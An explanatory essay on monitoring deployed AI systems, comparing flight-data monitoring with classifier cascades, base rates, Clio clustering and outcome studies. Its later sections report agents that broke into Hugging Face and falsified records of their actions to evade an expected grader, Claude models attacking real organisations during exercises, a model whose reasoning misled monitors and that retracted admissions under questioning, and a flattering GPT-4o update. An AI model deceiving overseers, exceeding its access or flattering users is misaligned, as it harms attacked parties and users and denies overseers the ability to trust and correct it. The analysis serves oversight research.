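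Driverless fleets have less need of a gatekeeper because they have no pilots to protect, but they still have people whose mistakes matter. Someone has to ask the agent in Novi why he or she answered "No". The question might have been confusing, the picture poor or the workload too high, and the agent will give a more useful answer if it doesn't put his or her job at risk. The same applies to the employee who approved the invoice agent's eleven emails.

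A general-purpose AI system lacks several things that made the school bus fault possible to find and measure. State law defined the event, so Austin could use its cameras to look for the same thing as Waymo's engineers. The faulty software ran only in cars that Waymo owned. Faults could be counted per mile and compared, if imperfectly, with those of human drivers. A developer can count tasks instead of miles, but nobody records how often human clerks demand money that customers have already paid.

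AI systems are also much harder for outsiders to check. Austin could count Waymo's violations without Waymo's help because the bus, the car and the number plate were all on a public street. When a chatbot gives a wrong dose, usually only one person sees it, and they may not recognise the mistake.

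## Detecting events in millions of conversations

Usually only the company that holds the logs could find every wrong dose, and it has far more conversations than its staff could read, so software has to do most of the searching. On an airliner this is the easy part, because software can detect a fast approach by subtracting one number from another and comparing the result with a limit. Deciding whether a reply contains unsafe advice takes judgement, and the monitor will sometimes get it wrong.

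A monitor can flag a harmless conversation or miss a harmful one. Recall measures the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, and precision measures the share of flagged conversations that are harmful.

### Cheap screens first, people last

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers show the tradeoffs of screening everything thoroughly. The company trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. One classifier checked the user's input and another checked the output. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also required 23.7% more computing power and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of its ordinary traffic.

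Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage design that needs less computation. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations, which a very small classifier called a probe turns into a score. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation and can screen every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go to a stronger classifier, which examines the reply together with the prompt. The United Nations University explainer *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that the probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges and that the system wrongly flags 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

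Google's researchers have tested a similar design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds, in which only the exchanges that score between them go to the larger model. Moving the thresholds closer together reduces computation, because the probe then classifies more of the doubtful exchanges alone.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the company monitors its most capable models when they act as agents, using tools in training and evaluations. Small classifiers check the activations at every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine all the agent's actions for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary,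 it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

OpenAI also runs a parallel system on customers' use of tools with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly released model in September 2026 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, says that a flag means the agent's actions need review, and does not establish that the agent disobeyed instructions or that the user broke a policy. A flag is like an exceedance that an airline's team has not yet validated.

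### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day it will raise 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only 0.9%, even though it classifies about 99% of all conversations correctly.

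The cause is the base rate, the share of all conversations that are harmful, which here is 1 in 10,000. Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when it applies to 999,900 harmless conversations. In a footnote to its mental health figures, OpenAI compares the problem to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

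A lower false alarm rate changes the reviewers' work completely. The last column assumes that a reviewer needs three minutes for each flag.

| False alarm rate | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Precision | Reviewing time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 504 hours |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 55 hours |
| 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% | 30 hours |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 10 hours |

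At a false positive rate of 1%, the company would need about 63 people working eight-hour days to review the flagged conversations. At 0.01%, two people would be enough. Better recall would help much less. If the first monitor caught all 100 harmful conversations, its precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1%.

False alarms also hide trends. Suppose the number of harmful conversations doubles to 200 a day. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the daily flags rise from 10,089 to 10,178, an increase of 89, which is less than the ordinary day-to-day variation of about 100. With a rate of 0.01%, they rise from 190 to 280, and anyone looking at a chart of daily flags would notice.

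Using two stages makes a low false-positive rate easier to reach. Suppose a cheap screen catches 95 of the 100 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, sending about 50,000 conversations to a stronger model. To end up with 100 false flags, the stronger model can wrongly flag 0.2% of the harmless conversations it receives, compared with 0.01% for a single stage. But these conversations are unusually hard to classify, because the screen has already mistaken them for harmful ones. Many will be like a novelist's questions about poisons. A team that tests the stronger model on random conversations will therefore overestimate its accuracy. The team should also set the screen's threshold low, because a later stage can't recover harmful conversations that the screen misses.

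The team can also monitor only a group of conversations where harm is more common. Suppose 5,000 of the million conversations, including half of the harmful ones, involve medicine for a child. The original monitor, with its 1% false alarm rate, would raise 45 correct flags and about 50 false ones in this group, a precision of 48%. But the team would no longer be looking for the other 50 harmful conversations.

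Airlines seldom face this difficulty because many of their events are common. The airline with the windy airport flagged 90 of 3,000 approaches, or 3%. If 3% of conversations were harmful, about three quarters of the original monitor's flags would be correct.

### Misses, and the rule of three

Developers can estimate a monitor's false alarm rate fairly well by running it on a random sample of traffic. Almost all traffic is harmless, so they can assume that nearly every flag is a mistake. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* includes such a test on long stretches of random traffic. To measure misses, the researchers used sets of attacks, because random traffic contains too few.

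In the example, the monitor misses ten harmful conversations a day among the nearly 990,000 it did not flag. A random sample of 10,000 of those would contain none of the ten about 90% of the time. This helps explain why OpenAI, according to IT Brief UK, cannot yet confidently measure its monitoring system's miss rate on open-ended real traffic. The company says it would need more targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system. A team can also plant known harmful conversations in the stream and count how many the monitor catches, but that tests only the kinds of harm the team thought to plant. Rao and colleagues note that some models can tell when they are being evaluated, so a capable model, unlike an aircraft's systems, may behave differently when it believes someone is watching.

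To show that an event is rare, the team has to check a random sample of all conversations, including those the monitor didn't flag. If it finds no events in *n* randomly chosen conversations, it can say with 95% confidence that the event occurs in fewer than 3 in *n*. This is called the rule of three, and the same calculation gave the figure of 275 million miles for driverless cars.

To say that an event is rarer than 1 in 10,000, the team has to check about 30,000 conversations and find none. At three minutes each, that is 1,500 hours, or most of a year's work for one person. If one case turns up, the team has to check about 47,000 in total and find no second case. These figures assume that reviewers recognise the event whenever they see it. If they recognise it only three times in four, they have to check about 40,000 conversations without finding a case, instead of 30,000.

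Even then, an event that occurs in just under 1 in 10,000 conversations would happen nearly 100 times a day at this chatbot. The calculation also doesn't cover next month's model, and detecting an event that depends on one unusual group of users may require a separate sample of that group.

The team might try to avoid the reading by estimating the number of harmful conversations from the number of flags, but small errors in the assumed false alarm rate would change the estimate greatly. The monitor raised 10,089 flags. If the team assumes that it flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones, the estimate is 100 harmful conversations. If the team instead assumes a false alarm rate of 0.99%, the estimate is 212, and at 1.01% it is minus 12.

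A better method is to have people read a random sample of the flags. If they read 2,000 and confirm 18, the team can estimate that about 90 of the day's flags were correct, without knowing the false alarm rate. The team still has to estimate separately how many events were not flagged. Reading even these samples means looking at strangers' conversations, nearly all of them harmless. Participants in NIST's workshops left open how to balance automated monitoring with human checks.

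### Clio

A monitor can find only the kinds of event that its designers gave it to look for. Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude, starts from the conversations and sorts them into groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Claude answers set questions about each conversation in a sample, such as what task the user wanted done, and omits private information. Ordinary software handles simple questions, such as how many messages there were.
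2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts them into groups, called clusters.
3. The software discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and short summary, again without private information.
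5. Claude checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
6. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad subjects down to thousands of narrow ones, and analysts browse them on a map.

If 400 parents asked about medicine for their toddlers, Clio might show an analyst a cluster named after children's doses without showing any parent's conversation. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, it reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, running it on the example's million daily conversations would cost under $500 a day.

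Clio's closest counterpart in aviation is the statistical analysis of every flight, because both can reveal patterns that no single record shows. In one case, Clio grouped many requests for search engine keywords on the same topic, made from different accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's usage policy, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. For safety work like this, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. Anthropic does not automatically punish users based on clusters.

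Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes made by their safety classifiers. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, and compared its average rating for each cluster with the share that the classifiers flagged. The two broadly agreed (the correlation was 0.71), and the clusters where they differed pointed to possible mistakes. The classifiers had often flagged statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters and advice on job applications, the latter possibly because CVs contain so much personal data. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Finding misses this way takes less effort than reading random conversations, but the researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, so the comparison will not reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

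Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is not useful for finding one person who makes a single very dangerous request. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a fundamental limitation. A company therefore needs classifiers to detect known dangers, even rare ones, and clustering to find common patterns that nobody has defined in advance.

Clusters are also a poor way to count events. In 2026 Anthropic, which by then called the system Anthropic Insights, let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The company's guidance to the researchers, in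 the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), warns against using the clusters to estimate how common a harm is. Anthropic's prompts for naming clusters aim to catch every possible harm, even at the risk of false alarms, so ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice". If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one in each. Two runs on the same conversations will also produce different clusters.

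The remedy is to add a "nothing notable" answer to each question and count with a classifier that uses fixed categories. A team could then use the clusters to understand what each category contains.

These systems protect privacy well but do not guarantee it. A team at Imperial College London could not identify any user from the data Anthropic published. However, in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from synthetic conversations in a local copy of Clio, despite its layers of protection.

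### OpenAI's estimates for mental health

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show possible signs of serious distress in a given week. These figures may be the nearest published equivalent to an airline's event rates. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so even a tiny share of users is many people.

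| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the features of such conversations and of good and bad replies. Outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions. OpenAI then ran its measuring tools on production traffic, accepting some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. It called the results its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially as its methods and users changed.

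The post gives no error rates for the tools, and even a small error rate matters when the percentages are this low. If the suicide figure were a simple count of flagged users and the tools wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, a third of the 1.2 million would be mistakes. The table's rows also overlap, because one person may show more than one sign. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

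An airline's event rates mostly describe how crews flew, but these rates describe the users' condition, much like a count of how often aircraft meet severe turbulence. An event rate for the model would be the share of these conversations in which ChatGPT replied badly. OpenAI estimated that its latest update had cut the number of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% both in conversations about psychosis and mania and in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It did not say what the rates had been before, so a 65% fall could mean from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%.

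OpenAI tested its updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. Its automated graders found that 92% of the model's replies met the company's standards, against 27% for the previous GPT-5 model. OpenAI built these tests from cases its existing models handled poorly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Multiplying the remaining 8% by the numbers of people in the table would therefore not give a valid estimate of how many received replies that fell short.

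OpenAI later began to compare forecast rates of bad behaviour with measured ones. The company's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how researchers replay earlier conversations with a new model, count its undesired replies, and repeat the measurement on real traffic after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four GPT-5 models, and that the researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they could see its usage data. A post with the same title as the paper states that, for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a method based on difficult prompts. This is closer to how airlines use event rates, since it tests whether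 a change had the expected effect. Agents are the hardest case because a replay has to imitate the files and network services that the agent used.

### When expert reviewers disagree

To estimate precision, someone has to judge whether a flag was correct. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians for its mental health work, and psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed more than 1,800 model replies. The reviewers agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability.

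Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If two clinicians each approved 70% of replies at random, they would agree 58% of the time. Agreement of 74% would give a kappa of about 0.38, close to the 0.42 for the three AI models that judged answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI does not publish the clinicians' approval rates, so the true kappa could be higher or lower.

Disagreement among clinicians affects comparisons between models less than it affects estimates of how often one model replies badly. The experts found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. A strict clinician and a lenient one who review replies from both models can each find an improvement, even though they disagree about how many replies were bad. But a company that relies on one clinician and reports bad replies in 2% of conversations about suicide might have reported 1% or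 4% with a different clinician. It could have two clinicians review each sampled conversation separately, and publish the share in which both found a bad reply alongside the share in which at least one did.

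## Harms that do not show in the logs

Even if a company's monitor flagged every conversation that showed signs of harm, and its clinicians always agreed about what they read, the company would still miss harm that leaves no sign in the conversation. For example, OpenAI's weekly estimates of distressed users count people whose distress shows in what they type, but don't measure how those people are a month later.

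A log can miss a harm for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

| Why the log misses the harm | Example | Where the harm appears |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong but looks right | A lawyer gets a citation to a case that does not exist | In court |
| The harm comes later and elsewhere | A user sends a message the chatbot drafted and loses a friend | In the user's life |
| It builds up over many harmless exchanges | A user chats every evening and sees fewer people | In the user's habits, months later |
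| It exists only across many people | Thousands of applicants send employers much the same letter | In the job market |
| The user likes it | A chatbot praises a reckless plan | Perhaps nowhere, until the plan fails |

### Answers that look right

In 2023 two New York lawyers in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases. The judge counted six fakes and fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. By the end of 2025 Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, had listed more than 500 court cases around the world involving material made up by AI.

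When an AI system gives a user a wrong legal citation, the log contains a legal question, an answer in the usual format and no complaint. A monitor could catch an invented case by looking up each citation in a database of judgments, but it would struggle to catch a real judgment cited for something the court never decided. Charlotin's list of court cases involving such errors can't show how often they happen, because opposing lawyers are paid to find fault with court briefs, and most letters to landlords don't get that scrutiny.

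An answer can also be merely worse than it should have been. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. The first began on 5 August 2025 and sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic increased the number, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The other two faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other sometimes discarded the most likely next word. Anthropic finished fixing all three in mid-September.

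Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their complaints from the usual ones. Its evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers may read conversations, particularly those not sent in as feedback, so the engineers could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. Airlines can remove the crew's names from a recording and let analysts study it freely, but a conversation may contain private information even without the user's name.

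At first, the misdirected requests would have barely changed the overall rate of faulty answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of Claude's answers normally have some fault, and that misdirected requests got faulty answers twice as often. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate rises from 5% to 5.04%. With 16% affected, it reaches 5.8%.

In March and April 2026, three product changes similarly made Claude Code worse, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. At first, neither the staff's own use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problem. One change, an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task required more, had passed several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop. The company credited users who had sent in specific examples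 with making it possible to find the faults. Programmers are well placed to report such faults because they can see when code doesn't run, whereas someone who gets slightly worse advice about a pension probably can't tell.

### Advice that people act on later

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most of them discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of that group said they had followed its advice. Even among people who rated their problem as very serious, 62% had. (These are their own accounts, and about 60% of a comparison group who had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice.)

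The researchers filtered every reply for harmful advice, later reviewed what the filter had caught, and judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Nearly all the advice passed the check, and most people acted on it. But the log ends before the results that would show whether the advice was good, such as whether a new job was any better.

Users sometimes come back and tell the chatbot what happened. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for what the paper calls disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with moral judgements or actions that do not reflect their own values. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in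 about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software.

Evidence that the harm had happened was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user had acted against their own values. In about 50 cases, users had sent partners, relatives or love interests messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately. Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as a lower bound, since their method detects harm only if the user mentions it in the same conversation. Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so they saw no reason to complain.

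The rates are also rough. Sharma and colleagues report that the rating model was within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time. But there are only four levels, from none to severe, so a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that wasn't severe.

### Many harmless conversations

That study rated each conversation separately, so it could not detect harm that builds up over months. Some lawsuits against chatbot companies allege this kind of harm.

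*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and those who did reported lower well-being. Heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others felt worse, which accounted for most of the link. This indirect effect was small, about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of chatbot use. The survey can't establish which came first, because people who are already seeing less of their friends may turn to a chatbot.

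Fréget, Reshef and Senik ran a randomised trial for *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026). They asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while another group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often. A reviewer might have found nothing to flag in these conversations, and chatbot logs don't record whether users eat alone.

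Repeated use can also change how people see the model itself. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model every day for five days. Some talked to a version that remembered earlier sessions or had a profile of them, and others to a version that knew nothing about them. Repeated use changed how close they felt to the model, and how competent they thought it was, more than personalisation did. Switching off a chatbot's memory would therefore not prevent all such changes.

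A developer could look for gradual changes by linking each account's conversations over time. But 30 days of logs would only just cover the French trial and fall far short of the year between the Character.AI surveys. Keeping a longer record of one person's private conversations would also be far more sensitive.

### Harms across a population

Suppose 2,000 people apply for the same 300 jobs and ask a chatbot to improve their covering letters. Each gets a better letter, and a reviewer who read all 2,000 conversations one at a time would approve every one. But the employers have 2,000 similar letters and can no longer use them to tell the applicants apart. A tool like Clio could show that the letters were alike, but somebody would have to ask the employers whether the similarity mattered.

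Lost skills are even harder to find in a log, because they show when the person is not using the AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported an example in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI, which its own records could not cover. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before the clinics adopted the AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall.

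Monitoring guidance tends not to cover harms like these. Rao and colleagues describe six kinds of monitoring, including one for whether a system promotes human flourishing. But they left out society-wide measurements, such as social indicators and economic trends, to keep the study manageable. A single developer would struggle to measure effects across society because it sees only its own users, who may also use other chatbots.

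### Users who like what harms them

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew because the model flattered users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model also agreed with people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. In this A/B test, the users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI went with the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong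 decision.

OpenAI thinks the fault came from several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Monitoring after release worked better than the tests. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. But the update had changed the model suddenly and crudely. If OpenAI had made the model slightly more agreeable in each of ten updates, every comparison with the previous version might have looked fine.

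Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in a sample of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user had taken up a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgements, and these users often showed signs of regret.

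The share of rated conversations with this potential also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talk about can't fully explain it. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and vulnerable people may have become more likely to leave ratings. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

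Training may not correct the problem either. Developers often train models with a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers tested one on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how often disempowering replies occurred. A programme that measures harm by users' ratings will therefore count some of its worst conversations as successes.

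### Asking users later, and comparing them with others

The simplest substitute for a log is to ask people how things turned out. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull, Sarma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,284 new users inside Ash, a mental health chatbot, at the start and again after four weeks. The survey covered sleep, relationships and satisfaction with life. It also covered grandiosity, an inflated view of oneself that a flattering chatbot might cause. Any developer with an app could cheaply run a similar survey.

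Without a comparison group, though, a survey like this can't show that the chatbot caused a change. People tend to try a mental health app when they feel particularly bad, and many would feel better four weeks later anyway. (Ash's maker also employs some of the researchers.) Surveys can also miss harm when people drop out, and the Character.AI survey lost 63% of its participants within a year. If 10% of users were harmed and were half as likely as everyone else to answer the second survey, only about 5% of the answers would come from them.

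A randomized trial can show cause, but the result depends on what the comparison group does. Luettgau and colleagues found that personal advice from GPT-4o had no lasting effect on well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. Both groups had talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether talking to chatbots is good or bad for people. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), 486 American students either got a well-being app called Flourish or went on a waiting list. Over six weeks the app slightly reduced loneliness and increased the students' sense of belonging. The French trial found the opposite effect on loneliness, but its participants used general-purpose tools and had to have a personal conversation every day, so results from one product can't be assumed to hold for another.

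Trials are also too small to detect rare harms. Suppose that using a chatbot doubles the yearly risk of a crisis from 1 in 1,000 people to 2 in 1,000. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Ethics also limits what trials can study. Luettgau and colleagues studied single conversations with members of the general public, partly because it would be hard to justify putting people through the intensive or crisis use that worries experts most.

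When developers hold back an update from a random group of users, they could at little extra cost survey users with and without it a month later, asking about sleep, friends and decisions they regret. OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update relied on ratings and usage, which were bound to favour a flattering model.

### Records, outside reports and finished work

For rare and serious harms, researchers could link chatbot use to records that other institutions already keep. With users' consent, a hospital system could match 200,000 accounts to its admissions and compare them with similar people who don't use the chatbot. It could give the developer only the totals, so that neither side saw the other's data about any one person. The same method would work with court records of evictions or debts. Linkage can find outcomes that a user would never report, including deaths. It is less able to show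 cause, because people heading for a crisis may use chatbots more. Comparing the same person's admissions before and after they started using the chatbot would help, though people may well start just as things are getting worse.

Outsiders can also report harm. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied the AI Incident Database, which its founders modelled on aviation's accident databases. It contained 962 incidents in March 2025, nearly all from news coverage. Aviation's databases draw on specialist investigations, whereas news stories rarely include enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same mistake. The database's editors have tried to get developers and deployers to respond, but only 48 incidents had an official response. Such reports can show that a kind of harm exists, as the first reports of invented citations did, but not how common it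 is. A harm with no obvious victim, such as 2,000 similar letters, will probably never be reported.

A team can audit an AI's finished work if there is something to check it against. A law firm could look up 300 randomly chosen citations each quarter. If all 300 were real and said what the brief claimed, the firm could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its citations were wrong. The building firm could check 100 payment demands a month against its bank statements, and it would soon find the customer who had already paid his £4,200. An audit measures how often the work is wrong, which neither a news report nor a user's rating can do. It doesn't work for advice about a marriage, because there is no record to check the advice against.

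Detecting lost skills requires testing the people who use the system. Airlines regularly send pilots back to a simulator to handle failures they may never meet on a regular flight. A hospital could likewise have its doctors do some colonoscopies each month without the AI and compare their detection rates over time.

### Why flight data misses less

An AI developer could fairly answer that flight data is incomplete too. A recorder can't capture that the captain was exhausted or why he banked to 60 degrees. Damage can also appear late, as when a heavy landing starts a crack that engineers find only months later.

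An airline knows within hours whether a flight landed safely, landed with damage or didn't land. The flight data mostly lacks the reasons for that outcome, and the gatekeeper can ring the crew to ask about them. Any crack that develops is in an aircraft that the airline owns and inspects on a schedule. By contrast, a chatbot's logs often don't show the outcome of a conversation, and the developer may have nobody to ask.

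Agents fall somewhere in between. Somebody will eventually learn the result of the invoice agent's task, since each customer pays, disputes the bill or says he has already paid. At present the customer's reply probably stays in an employee's inbox. If the firm attached each reply to the log of the task that produced the email, it could count false demands every month without reading any conversations.

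## Finding the cause after an event is flagged

Once the building firm can count its false payment demands, it has to find out why they happen. An airline's gatekeeper would ring the crew. The firm can ring the employee who approved the emails, but it can't question the agent's run, which ended with the task. An investigator can still read the log, test other copies of the same model and talk to the people who set the task. A developer can also search the training data.

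The best evidence on how reliable these substitutes are comes from incidents in 2026 in which AI agents reached real outside systems. None came from ordinary customer use, and most happened while companies were training or testing models. In the cybersecurity tests, the companies had switched off safeguards that are on for customers' agents. The incidents therefore can't show how often agents misbehave in public use, but investigators have studied them more closely than any others.

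### Reading the model's reasoning

The reasoning in a log can reveal a motive that would be hard to guess from the commands. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, some of them worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their reasoning showed that they expected an automated grader to read the records and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Without the reasoning, the agents would have seemed to be hiding their actions from the staff.

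A model's reasoning can also mislead investigators. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real organisations during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic at first concluded that the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the simulation, because they repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. It has since revised that explanation, and says it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs.

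The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers took each response the model had received during the incident and showed it on its own to a separate copy of Mythos 5. These copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning that nothing was real misled them too. An investigator should therefore check the reasoning against the tool results that the harness recorded and look for disagreements.

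### Asking the model

An investigator can cut off a log at any point, add a question, and have the model answer using only the log up to that point. In flight data monitoring, this would be like the gatekeeper being able to phone the captain at any moment during the approach.

Anthropic used this method to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its harmful plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to around 15% within about 200 actions and later to nearly zero, even though the evidence that the systems were real had grown. The share rose again to about 40% after the system condensed the earlier log for the second time.

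The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time when they described the question as private, and 13% otherwise. When they asked why it was continuing despite some chance of harm, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. A gatekeeper who heard a captain change his account this way would recheck the flight data.

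An investigator can use contradictory answers to decide where to look, but not to establish why the model acted as it did. The researchers also found weak signs in the model's activations that it sometimes expressed more confidence than its internal state reflected. One of the tools they used can produce false explanations, so this evidence is no stronger than the contradictory answers.

### Replaying the task with one thing changed

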